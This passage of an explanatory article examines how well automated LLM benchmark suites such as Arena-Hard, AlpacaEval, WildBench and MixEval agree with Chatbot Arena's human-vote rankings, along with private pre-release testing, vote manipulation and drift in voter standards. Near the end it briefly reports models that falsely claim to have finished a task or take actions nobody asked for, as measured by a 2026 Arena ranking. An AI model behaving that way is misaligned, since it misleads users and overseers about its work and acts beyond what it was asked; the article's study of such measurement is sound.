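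| Pairs in the wrong order | 19 | 21 | 34 |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

By Spearman's rho, MT-Bench looks almost as good as its rivals, but its agreement with confidence is only 26.6%. (The paper's discussion gives 22.6%, which is MT-Bench's separability.)

MT-Bench's agreement was low because it could not separate most pairs of models, though it put nearly all the pairs it did separate in the right order. It separated about 43 of the 190 pairs, while the arena separated about 163 (85.8%). Even if all 43 were in the right order, agreement could only reach 43 / 163 ≈ 26%, which is almost exactly the reported figure.

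MT-Bench's caution gives it a better Brier score than AlpacaEval, which separated far more pairs but made more confident mistakes. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, Arena-Hard still separated 83.7% of pairs, but its Brier score worsened from 0.069 to 0.170. A variant with 500 random arena prompts scored 0.215, hardly better than predicting 50% every time.

LMSYS also calculated a Brier score of 0.08 for a ranking based on 20,000 randomly chosen human votes among the same 20 models, compared with 0.07 for Arena-Hard. At five cents a vote, those votes would cost $1,000, while 20 runs of Arena-Hard cost $500 at the launch price. Arena-Hard's advantage over a modest number of paid votes is therefore more in speed and convenience than in cost.

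### What the builders reported

Arena-Hard's best-known figure is a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings. Li and colleagues obtained it by applying style control to both the suite's scores and the arena's. Other comparisons on the same 20 models gave lower correlations:

| Arena ranking | Arena-Hard score | Spearman | Agreement with confidence | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
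| English | Ordinary | 93.2% | 90.9% | 19 |
| Hard English prompts | Ordinary | 96.7% | 98.6% | 12 |
| Hard English prompts, style-controlled | Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.4% | 14 |
| Hard English prompts, style-controlled | Style-controlled | 98.6% | 98.6% | 6 |

The value 98.6% appears three times, once as a correlation and twice as agreement with confidence. The last row suits a developer who wants to predict the style-controlled ranking. For a developer who wants to know which answers arena visitors chose, including the effects of length and formatting, one of the first two rows is appropriate.

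For WildBench, Lin and colleagues reported Pearson correlations with arena ratings of 0.98 for WB-Reward and 0.95 for WB-Score. Both figures cover only the top six of 14 models and are based on the arena's May 20, 2024 ranking for hard English prompts. They focused on the top models because new models will mostly compete with the best existing ones, which is sensible but leaves only six data points for each correlation.

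Across all 14 models, WB-Reward still has the highest Pearson correlation, at 0.973 without the length rule. WB-Score falls to 0.940, behind both versions of AlpacaEval (0.951 and 0.952), although it was ahead of them among the top six. By Spearman's rho, WB-Score (0.943) is also behind Arena-Hard (0.965).

MixEval has a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with the general arena ranking of May 1, 2024, and MixEval-Hard has one of 0.96. Ni and colleagues list 34 chat models with arena ratings, the largest sample of the three benchmarks. The ratings run from 927 for MPT-7B-Chat to 1287 for GPT-4o. At those ratings, GPT-4o would win 89% of decided votes against MPT-7B-Chat, so the range includes many pairs that are easy to rank. In their table of correlations between benchmarks, Ni and colleagues mark any value based on fewer than 15 models as having insufficient data, and both of WildBench's samples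 are smaller than that.

### Why published figures for the same suite differ

Builders usually report their rivals' correlations next to their own. These are the published figures for Arena-Hard and for length-controlled AlpacaEval:

| Source | Measure | Models | Arena ranking | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Spearman | 20 | English | 0.941 | 0.908 |
| Li and colleagues | Spearman | 20 | English | 0.932 | 0.919 |
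| Li and colleagues | Spearman | 20 | Hard English, style-controlled | 0.949 | 0.881 |
| Lin and colleagues | Spearman | 14 | Hard English | 0.965 | 0.924 |
| Lin and colleagues | Pearson | 14 | Hard English | 0.925 | 0.951 |
| Lin and colleagues | Pearson | 6 | Hard English | 0.909 | 0.892 |

Arena-Hard is ahead in five rows and AlpacaEval in one, which differs from the row above only in the correlation measure. Arena-Hard scores do not rise linearly with arena ratings. From Mistral Large to Llama 3 70B, the rating rises by 55 points and the Arena-Hard score by only 3.4. From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4-Turbo, the rating rises by 19 points and the score by 22.2. A curve like this lowers Pearson's correlation but leaves Spearman's unchanged.

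The correlation also depends on which models are compared. Ni and colleagues report that MixEval's correlations are about 10% higher than those of the best rival, which puts Arena-Hard below 0.9. Arena-Hard's developers had reported 0.94. Ni and colleagues used every model on Arena-Hard's leaderboard and suspect that the developers left some out. Adding models often raises the correlation by widening the range of scores, but can lower it if the new models have similar scores or if the suite misjudges some of them.

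The arena also publishes more than one ranking. Ni and colleagues note that MixEval-Hard correlates slightly better with the arena's general ranking than the arena's English ranking does. Switching between arena rankings can therefore change the order of the models as much as switching to MixEval-Hard.

Even the first two rows of the table differ, although both cover the same 20 models and use an arena ranking from the same date. MT-Bench's correlation also changed between the two publications, from 0.913 to 0.899. Rerunning Arena-Hard would not affect the other two suites, so the reference ratings probably changed slightly. Differences of 0.01 are therefore too small to interpret, and suites can be compared fairly only within the same row.

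### How uncertain a correlation from six models is

A common way to estimate the uncertainty of a Pearson correlation starts by converting r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1 / √(n − 3) for n models. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an approximate 95% interval. For WB-Reward's 0.984 on six models, z is 2.41 and the standard error is 0.58. The interval for z runs from 1.28 to 3.54, which corresponds to correlations from 0.86 to 0.998. Arena-Hard's 0.909 on the same six models has an interval from 0.37 to 0.99.

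These intervals overlap widely, but that is not a formal test of whether the correlations differ. Both correlations use the same models and arena ratings, so an unusual rating for one model affects both. Williams's test accounts for this when comparing two correlations that share a variable. It gives a p-value of about 0.18 on the published scores of the six models, so the data do not show that WB-Reward predicts arena ratings better than Arena-Hard does.

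The result also depends on which model ranks sixth. Llama 3 8B is sixth with an arena rating of 1144, and Qwen1.5-72B is seventh with 1143. If these two models swapped places, WB-Reward's correlation would fall from 0.98 to 0.90 and Arena-Hard's from 0.91 to 0.86.

With 20 models, the intervals are narrower but still overlap. The same method is only a rough guide for Spearman correlations, where it gives intervals of about 0.83 to 0.97 for Arena-Hard's 0.932 and 0.76 to 0.96 for MT-Bench's 0.899. Measures of separability are also uncertain. *Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a 95% interval of 0.54 to 1.19 for its measure of how well AIME 2024, a small mathematics test, separates models.

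### What happens when scores are close

Developers mostly compare models much closer in performance than those in a validation study, such as two versions trained from the same base model. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) tested how well suites rank such models. They recalculated Kendall's tau using only pairs of models whose scores on the suite differ by less than a chosen margin, a method from earlier research on automatic summaries. A margin of two points is about the size of the improvements recent papers report on most of these suites.

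| Suite | All pairs | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.555 | 0.076 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.633 | 0.333 | 0.384 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 |

For MixEval-Hard, a tau of 0.867 means that about 93% of all model pairs are in the right order, but the share falls to about 54% among pairs within two points of each other. For Arena-Hard, it falls from 89% to 60%. MT-Bench scores answers out of ten, so half a point is a more suitable margin, and tau falls from 0.788 for all pairs to 0.349 for pairs within that margin.

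These values come from small numbers of pairs, which Xu and colleagues do not list. Some results for margins below two points are clearly too noisy to use. MixEval-Hard's tau is −1.000 for pairs within 0.3 points, meaning it ranked every such pair in the wrong order, and −0.600 for pairs within 0.5 points.

The table of models that Ni and colleagues published allows a rough check of how well MixEval-Hard ranks close models. Of its 561 pairs with arena ratings, 45 are less than two points apart on MixEval-Hard. The arena ratings of late May 2024 order 25 of these the same way as MixEval-Hard and 19 the opposite way, with one tie, which gives a tau of about 0.13. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.3, so the result is compatible with guessing and with a modest ability to rank close models, but not with a tau of 0.87.

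Some of this drop is unavoidable. The standard error of the gap between two models on MixEval-Hard is roughly two points, so even a suite that measured exactly the right thing would often reverse a one-point lead. On Arena-Hard's first leaderboard, eight models scored between 22.8 and 24.8, each with a margin of error of about two points, so their order was mostly noise.

Another part of the drop comes from near-ties in the arena ratings. In 10 of the 19 reversed pairs, the ratings differ by less than ten points, so voters would choose the higher-rated model less than 52% of the time. A suite can hardly be faulted for reversing those pairs. But some of the errors are serious, such as ranking GPT-3.5-Turbo above Claude 3 Haiku when voters clearly preferred Haiku.

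Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, avoid this problem. They select model pairs by the gap in arena ratings, not suite scores, and leave out pairs whose arena confidence intervals overlap. The remaining pairs are close, but the human votes still show which model is better.

Gao and colleagues also found that agreement fell sharply for closely rated models. With AlpacaEval's prompts and GPT-4o as the judge, tau dropped by 25 points when they included only pairs with arena ratings up to about 40 points apart. Voters prefer the higher-rated model in such a pair up to 56% of the time. The study's 18 models form only 153 pairs, so its results for the closest pairs also rest on few comparisons. But the two studies selected pairs differently and found the same pattern, so the selection alone is unlikely to have produced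 it.

Random error also limits how well two good benchmarks can agree. Suppose two independent benchmarks measure the same quality, and each puts a given pair of models in the right order with probability p. They agree on the pair with probability p² + (1 − p)², so its expected contribution to tau is (2p − 1)². That is 0.81 if p is 0.95, but only 0.04 if p is 0.6. *STRABLE* (2026), a study of benchmarks for tabular data, proves that disagreement between two such benchmarks eventually shrinks exponentially as they grow, at a rate set by the pair of models that is hardest to distinguish. Adding prompts would therefore reduce the random error in how a suite ranks close models, but it would not correct a difference between what the suite rewards and what people like.

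### Single baselines, tested with human votes

Arena-Hard compares every model with one baseline. Xu and colleagues measured the effect of this design separately from judge errors by using human votes in place of a judge model. They took 55,000 public votes on 64 models and ranked the models using only comparisons with a fixed baseline. They did this with each of the ten most common models as the baseline and compared each ranking with the official arena ranking.

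Kendall's tau with human rankings was 0.583 for the best baseline, Claude Instant 1, and 0.399 for the worst, GPT-4-1106-preview, which AlpacaEval uses as its baseline. This fits the finding that judge models rank other models poorly when comparing them with a very strong baseline.

The low values come partly from small samples, not just from using a single baseline. Claude Instant 1 appeared in 4,136 comparisons, an average of 66 for each of the other 63 models. A win rate from 66 votes has a margin of error of about 12 points, so even a perfect baseline would have given a noisy ranking. But noise does not explain why GPT-4-1106-preview did worst, because it had the most votes of the ten.

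Changing the baseline's strength did not make AlpacaEval useful for ranking close models. Xu and colleagues tried 20 baselines on 46 models. Whether the baselines came from the top, middle or bottom of the arena ranking, the average tau was between 0.71 and 0.75 over all pairs, but between −0.01 and 0.14 for pairs within two points.

WildBench's average over three baselines seemed to do better. On 21 models, its tau was 0.900 over all pairs and 0.455 for pairs within two points, while each baseline alone had a tau of zero or less for such close pairs. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that combining baselines helps, but their published scores include only 11 such pairs, of which WildBench ranked eight correctly and three incorrectly. Coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in nine. The values for the single baselines come from even fewer pairs.

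Using three baselines also takes three times as many verdicts as using one. Xu and colleagues ran AlpacaEval with several baselines but kept the total number of verdicts the same by choosing a baseline at random for each prompt. For close pairs, tau stayed between 0.04 and 0.08. Any advantage of WildBench's approach may therefore come from the extra verdicts.

### Finding out which part of a suite helps

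A suite's high correlation with human rankings does not show which of its parts is responsible. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval differ in their prompts, judge instructions, verdict scales and scoring formulas. Gao and colleagues changed these parts one at a time and measured the Spearman correlation with the arena ranking of the 18 models in their study.

Arena-Hard's prompts gave better rankings than AlpacaEval's for all 12 judges when the judges compared two answers and named a winner. The gain was small for GPT-4-Turbo (0.911 to 0.938) and large for Qwen 2.5 72B (0.486 to 0.841). Gao and colleagues' results include exceptions to their claim that Arena-Hard's prompts always do better. When Llama 3.1 70B graded answers one at a time and a Bradley-Terry model combined the grades, AlpacaEval's prompts gave 0.884 and Arena-Hard's gave 0.721.

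Arena-Hard's five-step verdict scale did not improve agreement with human rankings in most cases. With Arena-Hard's prompts and usual baseline (GPT-4-0314), Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.899 as a judge when it only named a winner and 0.810 when it used the five-step scale. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.928 and 0.889, respectively. With only 18 models, this smaller gap could be due to chance, but most judges show the same pattern. Weaker judges may have trouble following the more complicated instructions.

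Their advice for building a suite is fairly simple:

- Use difficult prompts from real users, and spend extra money on more prompts before adding comparisons for each prompt.
- With a weaker judge, ask which of two answers is better instead of asking for grades. With a strong judge, the two methods do about equally well.
- Use a baseline model to save money, since this costs little accuracy with most strong judges.
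- Choose the judge by how well it ranks whole models, not by how often it agrees with people on single answers.

Judges that do well on single answers do not always produce the best ranking of models. Gao and colleagues ranked judges by each of these abilities, using the same prompts and answers, and got substantially different orders. A consistent preference for one model distorts a ranking more than random mistakes, which mostly cancel out.

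### Towards a standard test of agreement

Every benchmark builder has designed their own validation test, which makes the results hard to compare. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) call this kind of check "benchmark agreement testing". *Benchmark Agreement Testing Done Right*, another version of their work, analyzes over 40 benchmarks and reports that methodological choices builders tend to overlook can significantly change the result.

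Perlitz and colleagues propose best practices and have released BenchBench, a Python package that runs the tests, along with a leaderboard that rates benchmarks by how well they agree with others. Running all suites through the same code, on the same models, would remove most discrepancies between published figures. But a benchmark can agree with other benchmarks without agreeing with people. If most suites use judges that favor long answers, a suite without that bias could get a lower rating.

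Two recent papers on other kinds of benchmark report agreement more fully. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the effects of changes in a company. Its scores for 12 models have a rank correlation of 0.92 with the models' results on 33 real changes, but the lower end of the 95% interval is 0.50. A formula based only on the number of models would put the lower end near 0.73, so the published interval probably also reflects the small number of real changes. The study set its main criteria before running the benchmark and marks the one check added later. The correlation stays at 0.90 or above when any one model is left out, but it can fall to 0.73 when one of the four sources of real changes is left out.

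*EvalBuilder* (2026) examines whether language models can build cheaper versions of existing benchmarks. It withholds some models' results until the new benchmark is finished, then tests whether the benchmark ranks those models correctly. This prevents a builder from adjusting the benchmark to fit the models used to check it. The study also reports the share of model pairs ranked in the right order, counting a tie as a mistake if the original benchmark has a clear winner.

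The 2024 suites had no such safeguard for some of their choices. Lin and colleagues, for example, tuned WildBench's length rule on the same arena ratings they used to validate the suite. That rule made little difference, but tuning many more settings this way could inflate a correlation considerably.

### Checklist for a claimed correlation

1. **Find the formula.** Agreement of 90% and a correlation of 0.90 are different claims. For Kendall's tau without ties, (1 + tau) / 2 is the share of pairs in the right order.
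2. **Count the models and look for an interval.** If there is none, the formula with 1 / √(n − 3) gives a rough one. With fewer than 15 models, treat differences between suites as unproven unless a test on the shared models shows otherwise.
3. **See who chose the models.** Recalculate the correlation without the highest and lowest ones, and check whether moving the cut-off by one place changes it.
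4. **Identify the arena ranking.** Note its date, language and type of prompt, and whether style control applies to the arena, the suite or both.
5. **Compare rivals only on equal terms.** They need the same models, the same arena ranking and the same measure.
6. **Ask whether the builder tuned the suite on the same models.** Results on models held back until the end are better evidence.
7. **Check precision separately.** Look for separability, and for a Brier score to see whether the suite is often confidently wrong.
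8. **Look at pairs as close as the models you want to compare.** Ask how many such pairs there were and whether the human votes could tell them apart. If the study has no such pairs, its correlation is not evidence that a two-point gain is real.

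## What arena votes do and do not measure

Builders treat the arena's ranking as the correct answer when they validate a suite. If voters tend to misjudge something, a suite that predicts their votes well will reproduce their errors.

### What one vote records

Arena doesn't require voters to check facts or run programs before they vote. For example, a visitor might ask when a tax return is due and get one answer that gives the right date in a single line, and another that gives a wrong date with a friendly explanation and a list of documents to prepare. A visitor who doesn't know the date may well prefer the second answer, and that vote counts as much as any other.

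Most votes also follow a very short exchange. About 86% of the votes Chen and colleagues studied came after a single prompt and its two answers. Such a vote can't show whether a model would still follow an instruction twenty messages later. Long documents are missing as well, because the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

A single vote is a noisy guide to which model is better. When two models' ratings were at least 20 points apart, the higher-rated one won only 66.7% of decided votes. Some of the remaining votes probably went to answers that were better, and others were mistakes. Those mistakes average out only if voters don't tend to make the same ones.

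### Private testing before release

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues examined how Arena turned votes into a ranking. They combined records of two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking. The team began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer comparisons than competitors' models.

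"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some companies entered several unreleased versions of a model in Chatbot Arena under code names and published only the score of the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private entries from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. They identified the owners of unnamed models by asking the models themselves, so some attributions may be wrong.

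Picking the best of several scores raises the published score for two reasons. The versions may differ in quality, so the company picks a better one. But each score also contains luck, and the version with the highest score has usually been lucky. If N identical versions have scores with standard error s, the highest score will on average exceed the true value by

s × m(N)

Here m(N) is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

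In its reply, Arena estimated the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula gives the same figure for luck alone. More than a third of arena votes are ties or "both are bad", and at that rate 3,000 votes leave a standard error of about 5 points (5 × 2.25 ≈ 11). Arena adds that the boost disappears as fresh votes arrive after the release. This is true of the part due to luck, provided new votes keep coming.

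Singh and colleagues simulated versions that also differ in quality. The gain then depends on the size of those differences, which they had to assume. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. If luck played no part, the standard deviation between versions would have to be about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 points to produce the second. The simulated gains are not estimates of what companies actually gained.

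"The Leaderboard Illusion" also reports two tests on Arena itself. Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model, scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena objects that the margins of error overlap. With margins of about 20 points either way, chance would often produce a 17-point gap. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, about 2.2 standard errors apart. This is moderate evidence that versions of one model can differ enough for the choice between them to matter.

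Arena considers score gains desirable when they come from real differences in quality, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is a reasonable defense of private testing as a service to developers. But the public ranking then compares one company's best of 27 attempts with another company's only attempt. Choosing versions by arena votes also favors what those voters like, which may not be what the company's customers want.

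In April 2025, Arena wrote that Meta's Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version that developers could download. Until then, anyone validating a suite on the downloadable Llama 4 would have compared that model's answers with a different model's Arena rating.

### Unequal exposure

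Arena also showed some companies' models far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of all comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small company. Arena replies that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

If the Bradley-Terry model describes the votes correctly, extra comparisons only make a rating more precise. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, warn that the ratings can be biased if the model does not fit, for example when preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 60% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, all three get the same rating. If Arena pairs A with B three times as often as either of the other pairs, A ends up about 40 points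 above B and 20 above C, even though the win rates have not changed. Cycles this strong may be rare when many kinds of prompts are averaged, but a much weaker one could reorder models two points apart.

Retiring models can distort a ranking in a similar way. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, they gradually changed the prompts from one kind of task to another. Removing one model halfway changed the final order, because its old results reflected only the first kind of task. Arena's real prompts have changed too, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A suite validated against a ranking with many retired models is therefore partly validated against prompts from an earlier period.

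Greater exposure in the arena also gives a developer more data. A company that serves its model through its own API receives every prompt sent to that model, while other developers could request only 20% of the data collected on their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

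Arena disputed several other claims, including one about its testing policy. That policy goes back to a post in which LMSYS (2024) mentioned "preview testing" of new models with their developers.

| Claim by Singh and colleagues | Arena's reply | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Arena had no stated policy of letting companies test many versions privately | Its rules had been public since March 2024 | Preview testing was public. Arena promised to state explicitly that several versions are allowed, so the old rules were probably unclear on this |
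| Arena favored large companies | Any provider could test models, and Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI | Companies made very unequal use of private testing, but this doesn't show that Arena turned others away |
| Fully open-source models received only 8.9% of the data | Open models received 40.9% | Arena also counts models with downloadable weights. On that definition, Singh and colleagues' figures add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree |

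### Training on arena data raises Arena-Hard scores

To test whether access to arena data matters, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Each version saw about 166,000 examples, and only the share taken from arena comparisons differed. GPT-4o then compared their answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Share of arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
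|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on Arena-Hard rose by 112% in relative terms. Arena objects that the result does not measure gains on Arena itself, because Arena-Hard is a fixed test of 500 prompts graded by a model, with no human votes. The objection is correct, but the result is still a problem for anyone who uses Arena-Hard.

No people compared the three versions, so the experiment cannot show whether arena visitors would have shared GPT-4o's preference. If they would have, the extra data would be worth about 200 rating points, a large advantage for companies that have it. If not, a developer can double an Arena-Hard score while gaining much less with arena voters, even though the suite's scores correlate highly with arena ratings.

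Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the model had adapted to Arena's prompts without improving in general. This evidence is weak because the arena data may have made the model a better assistant for everyone in ways a multiple-choice test hardly measures. Blind votes from people who don't use Arena would be a better test.

### Manipulated votes and narrow leads

Several studies from 2024 and 2025, which Singh and colleagues review, found that people can manipulate a ranking like Arena's with little effort. An attacker works out which model wrote an answer, although the site hides the names, and then votes for the model they want to promote. Arena makes this harder by detecting bots, limiting votes from each IP address and looking for malicious users. But it removes suspicious votes before it releases data, so outsiders can't easily tell how many manipulated votes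 remain.

A few honest votes can also decide the top places. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that dropping a handful of votes can change which model ranks first. By a rough calculation, the leading model's two-point rating lead in September 2026 corresponds to about 0.3 percentage points of win rate. That lead would have vanished if about 80 of the model's 27,189 votes had gone the other way.

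Up to August 2024, the most active 1% of voters, identified by network address, cast 22% of the votes that Chen and colleagues analyzed. If these voters share unusual tastes, the ratings will partly reflect those tastes.

### Voters have become harder to please

Chen and colleagues studied whether voters' standards change. All the models in their 1.26 million votes were fixed versions, either dated releases that companies promise not to change or models with published weights. For each vote, they fitted the equation

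y = α + β × months + error

where y is 1 for a vote of "both are bad" and 0 otherwise. Each of the 2,231 pairs of models has its own α, so β measures only how verdicts on the same two models change over time.

The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18. The rise also appears without the regression. Fourteen pairs had 50 or more votes in both years. Voters chose "both are bad" more often in 2024 than in 2023 for all fourteen, and the average share went up from 15.5% to 23.3%.

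Visitors might have asked harder questions over time, or the tougher voters might have arrived later. Chen and colleagues tested these explanations by narrowing the comparison:

| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Same pair of models | 1.71 |
| Same pair, easy English prompts without follow-ups | 1.30 |
| Same pair, comparing each voter only with themselves | 1.90 |
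| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
| Same pair, first votes of newcomers, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Harder questions are unlikely to explain the rise, because it appears on easy prompts. People who stayed became stricter, and newcomers were stricter from their first vote. Chen and colleagues suggest that people judge a model against the other AI systems they have used, so an unchanged model seems worse as the others improve. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the log doesn't record which systems voters had used elsewhere.

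Voters' choices between two answers were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decided votes changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. It had fallen during 2023, but there were few votes then. This supports using arena votes to order models. The share of "both are bad" votes is a poor measure of progress, because it was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end, even though an average model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023.

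Stricter voters can still shrink the gaps between ratings. Chen and colleagues' own ratings count "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose the stronger of two models always wins two thirds of decided votes, but the share of decided votes falls from 64% to 54% because more voters choose "both are bad". The stronger model's fitted lead then falls from 75 points to 63, even though voters who pick a winner favor it as often as before. A 10-point lead therefore may not mean the same thing in different years' rankings.

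A site can compare acceptance over time by continuing to show some unchanged models and subtracting the drift in verdicts on them from other models' results. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 models, using only votes on other models to estimate the drift. The correction reduced the average monthly rise in acceptance from 1.40 points to 0.19.

A judge model with fixed weights doesn't have this drift, so old and new scores are easier to compare. But its standard also stays as it was when the model was built. If users have since become stricter, an answer that scores 7 with GPT-4-Turbo as judge may satisfy fewer people now than it did in 2024.

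### One ranking for people who disagree

An overall ranking can poorly reflect the preferences of most of the voters who produced it. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked up to 20 models separately for each of the 115 people who had cast at least 25 votes in a public set of early arena votes. The rank correlation between a personal ranking and the overall one averaged 0.43 with Elo ratings and only 0.04 with Bradley-Terry ratings. They conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users.

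Each person cast too few votes to support that conclusion. The voters averaged 59 queries, so each of 20 models would appear only about six times per person, and its personal rating would have a standard error of more than 100 points. If the models' true ratings have a standard deviation of 100 points, even a voter who agreed exactly with the majority would get a personal ranking that correlates at only about 0.65 with the overall one. Differences in taste may explain part of the remaining gap, but the averages don't show how much.

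The two rating methods also handle small samples differently. If a model loses its only two comparisons, its Elo rating drops by about 30 points, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit pushes its rating as low as the program allows. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to personal preferences, but it is also more sensitive to noise. A better test would split each person's votes in half and check whether the halves agree more with each other than with other people's votes.

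They also trained a program to predict a person's ratings from the topics and writing style of their queries. For Elo ratings, its error was 35% lower than that of predicting the average for everyone. However, they chose the program's design using the same 18 people they tested it on, so the improvement is probably smaller for new users.

### Human votes from another source

The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a model ranking based on votes from users of a chat application run by Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI. The application offers models from several developers and occasionally asks a person mid-conversation to compare the next answer from their current model with one from another model. Both models' names stay hidden until the person votes. The person can decline before seeing the answers. After a vote, the conversation continues from the winning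 answer.

These votes are closer to ordinary use than most arena votes because they come up in conversations people were already having. Coding makes up 12.4% of the prompts and reasoning tasks 4.0%, so the mix is far less technical than Arena-Hard's. Each person has one verified account, and people with fewer than 20 comparisons make up 95.3% of the total. The users are still not typical of the public, since 88.6% have a college degree and their median age is 31.

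In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat ranked first and Claude Opus 4.1 second. More surprisingly, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1033 with extended thinking, in which the model works through a problem before answering, and 1075 without it. Claude's thinking versions did better on difficult prompts, but these were too rare to change the overall result. A suite of hard prompts would probably rank the thinking versions higher than these users did.

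Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Scale AI's style adjustment accounts for loading time as well as length and formatting, because people tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests they may see a long wait as a sign of careful work. Thinking models are slower, so the adjustment lowers their scores. Without it, the two versions of Claude Opus 4.1 shared second place.

Showdown voters also preferred longer answers. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Two groups of voters can share this preference, so agreement between the Scale and Arena rankings would not prove that either measures accuracy.

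### Answers and whole products

People who choose a chat assistant consider more than its answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed 388 users in late 2025, mostly through technology forums and professional networks. Of those who gave complete information, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months.

Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.80 for Claude, 3.78 for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and 3.51 for Gemini. No difference between any two products was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Only 45 people rated Claude and 40 rated DeepSeek, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

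The reasons for choosing a product varied more. ChatGPT's users cared most about its interface, DeepSeek's about recommendations from other people, and Grok's about its content policy. ChatGPT users who had started with it rated it 4.16, while those who had tried another assistant first rated it 2.82. Habit may explain some of this gap, but people who switched may also have had different needs.

A blind vote compares answers more fairly because it removes the effect of brand and habit, but it leaves out things that matter in daily use. When Awan and colleagues asked about frustrations, 10.0% of the 170 replies mentioned lost context and 8.8% mentioned usage limits. A short, free comparison is unlikely to reveal either. False statements were the most common complaint, at 22.4%, and voters penalize these only if they notice them. A developer who wants to predict which product people will keep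 using therefore needs evidence from the product itself, such as how many users return.

### Arena in late 2026

The Berkeley research project behind Arena became a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., as McKay reports in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. The company first used the name LMArena and later Arena. By June 2026, it counted more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

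Arena raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In October 2026 it raised $200 million more at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led that round.

The revenue comes from a paid evaluation service for AI developers and other companies. It had reached $100 million a year by June, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Arena thus sells evaluations to companies whose models it may also rank, which is a conflict of interest but not evidence that Arena has changed any ranking. The conflict is a good reason to give independent researchers access to the votes.

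Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the scores of all private versions, cap their number, remove open and closed models at equal rates, and choose pairs to reduce uncertainty. They also wanted a complete list of retired models. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* partly met this last request by promising a public list of models retired from June 15, 2025 onward. The same policy let every provider test several versions before release, limited only by the system's capacity.

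Arena's rules, updated on April 30, 2026, require a company that wants a score for an unreleased model to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. The score is preliminary until then. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until it can be retested. These rules address the problem with Llama 4, but they don't stop a company from testing several versions and choosing the one with the luckiest score.

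Arena's default ranking, which has controlled for style since May 2025, is based on ordinary votes, which can miss some faults. For example, a visitor who believes a model's false claim to have finished a task may vote for that model. In October 2026 Arena announced a ranking of how well models keep to what users want. According to IT之家, it covers whether a model takes actions nobody asked for, attributes statements to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the first version, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

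## Keeping a suite useful as models change

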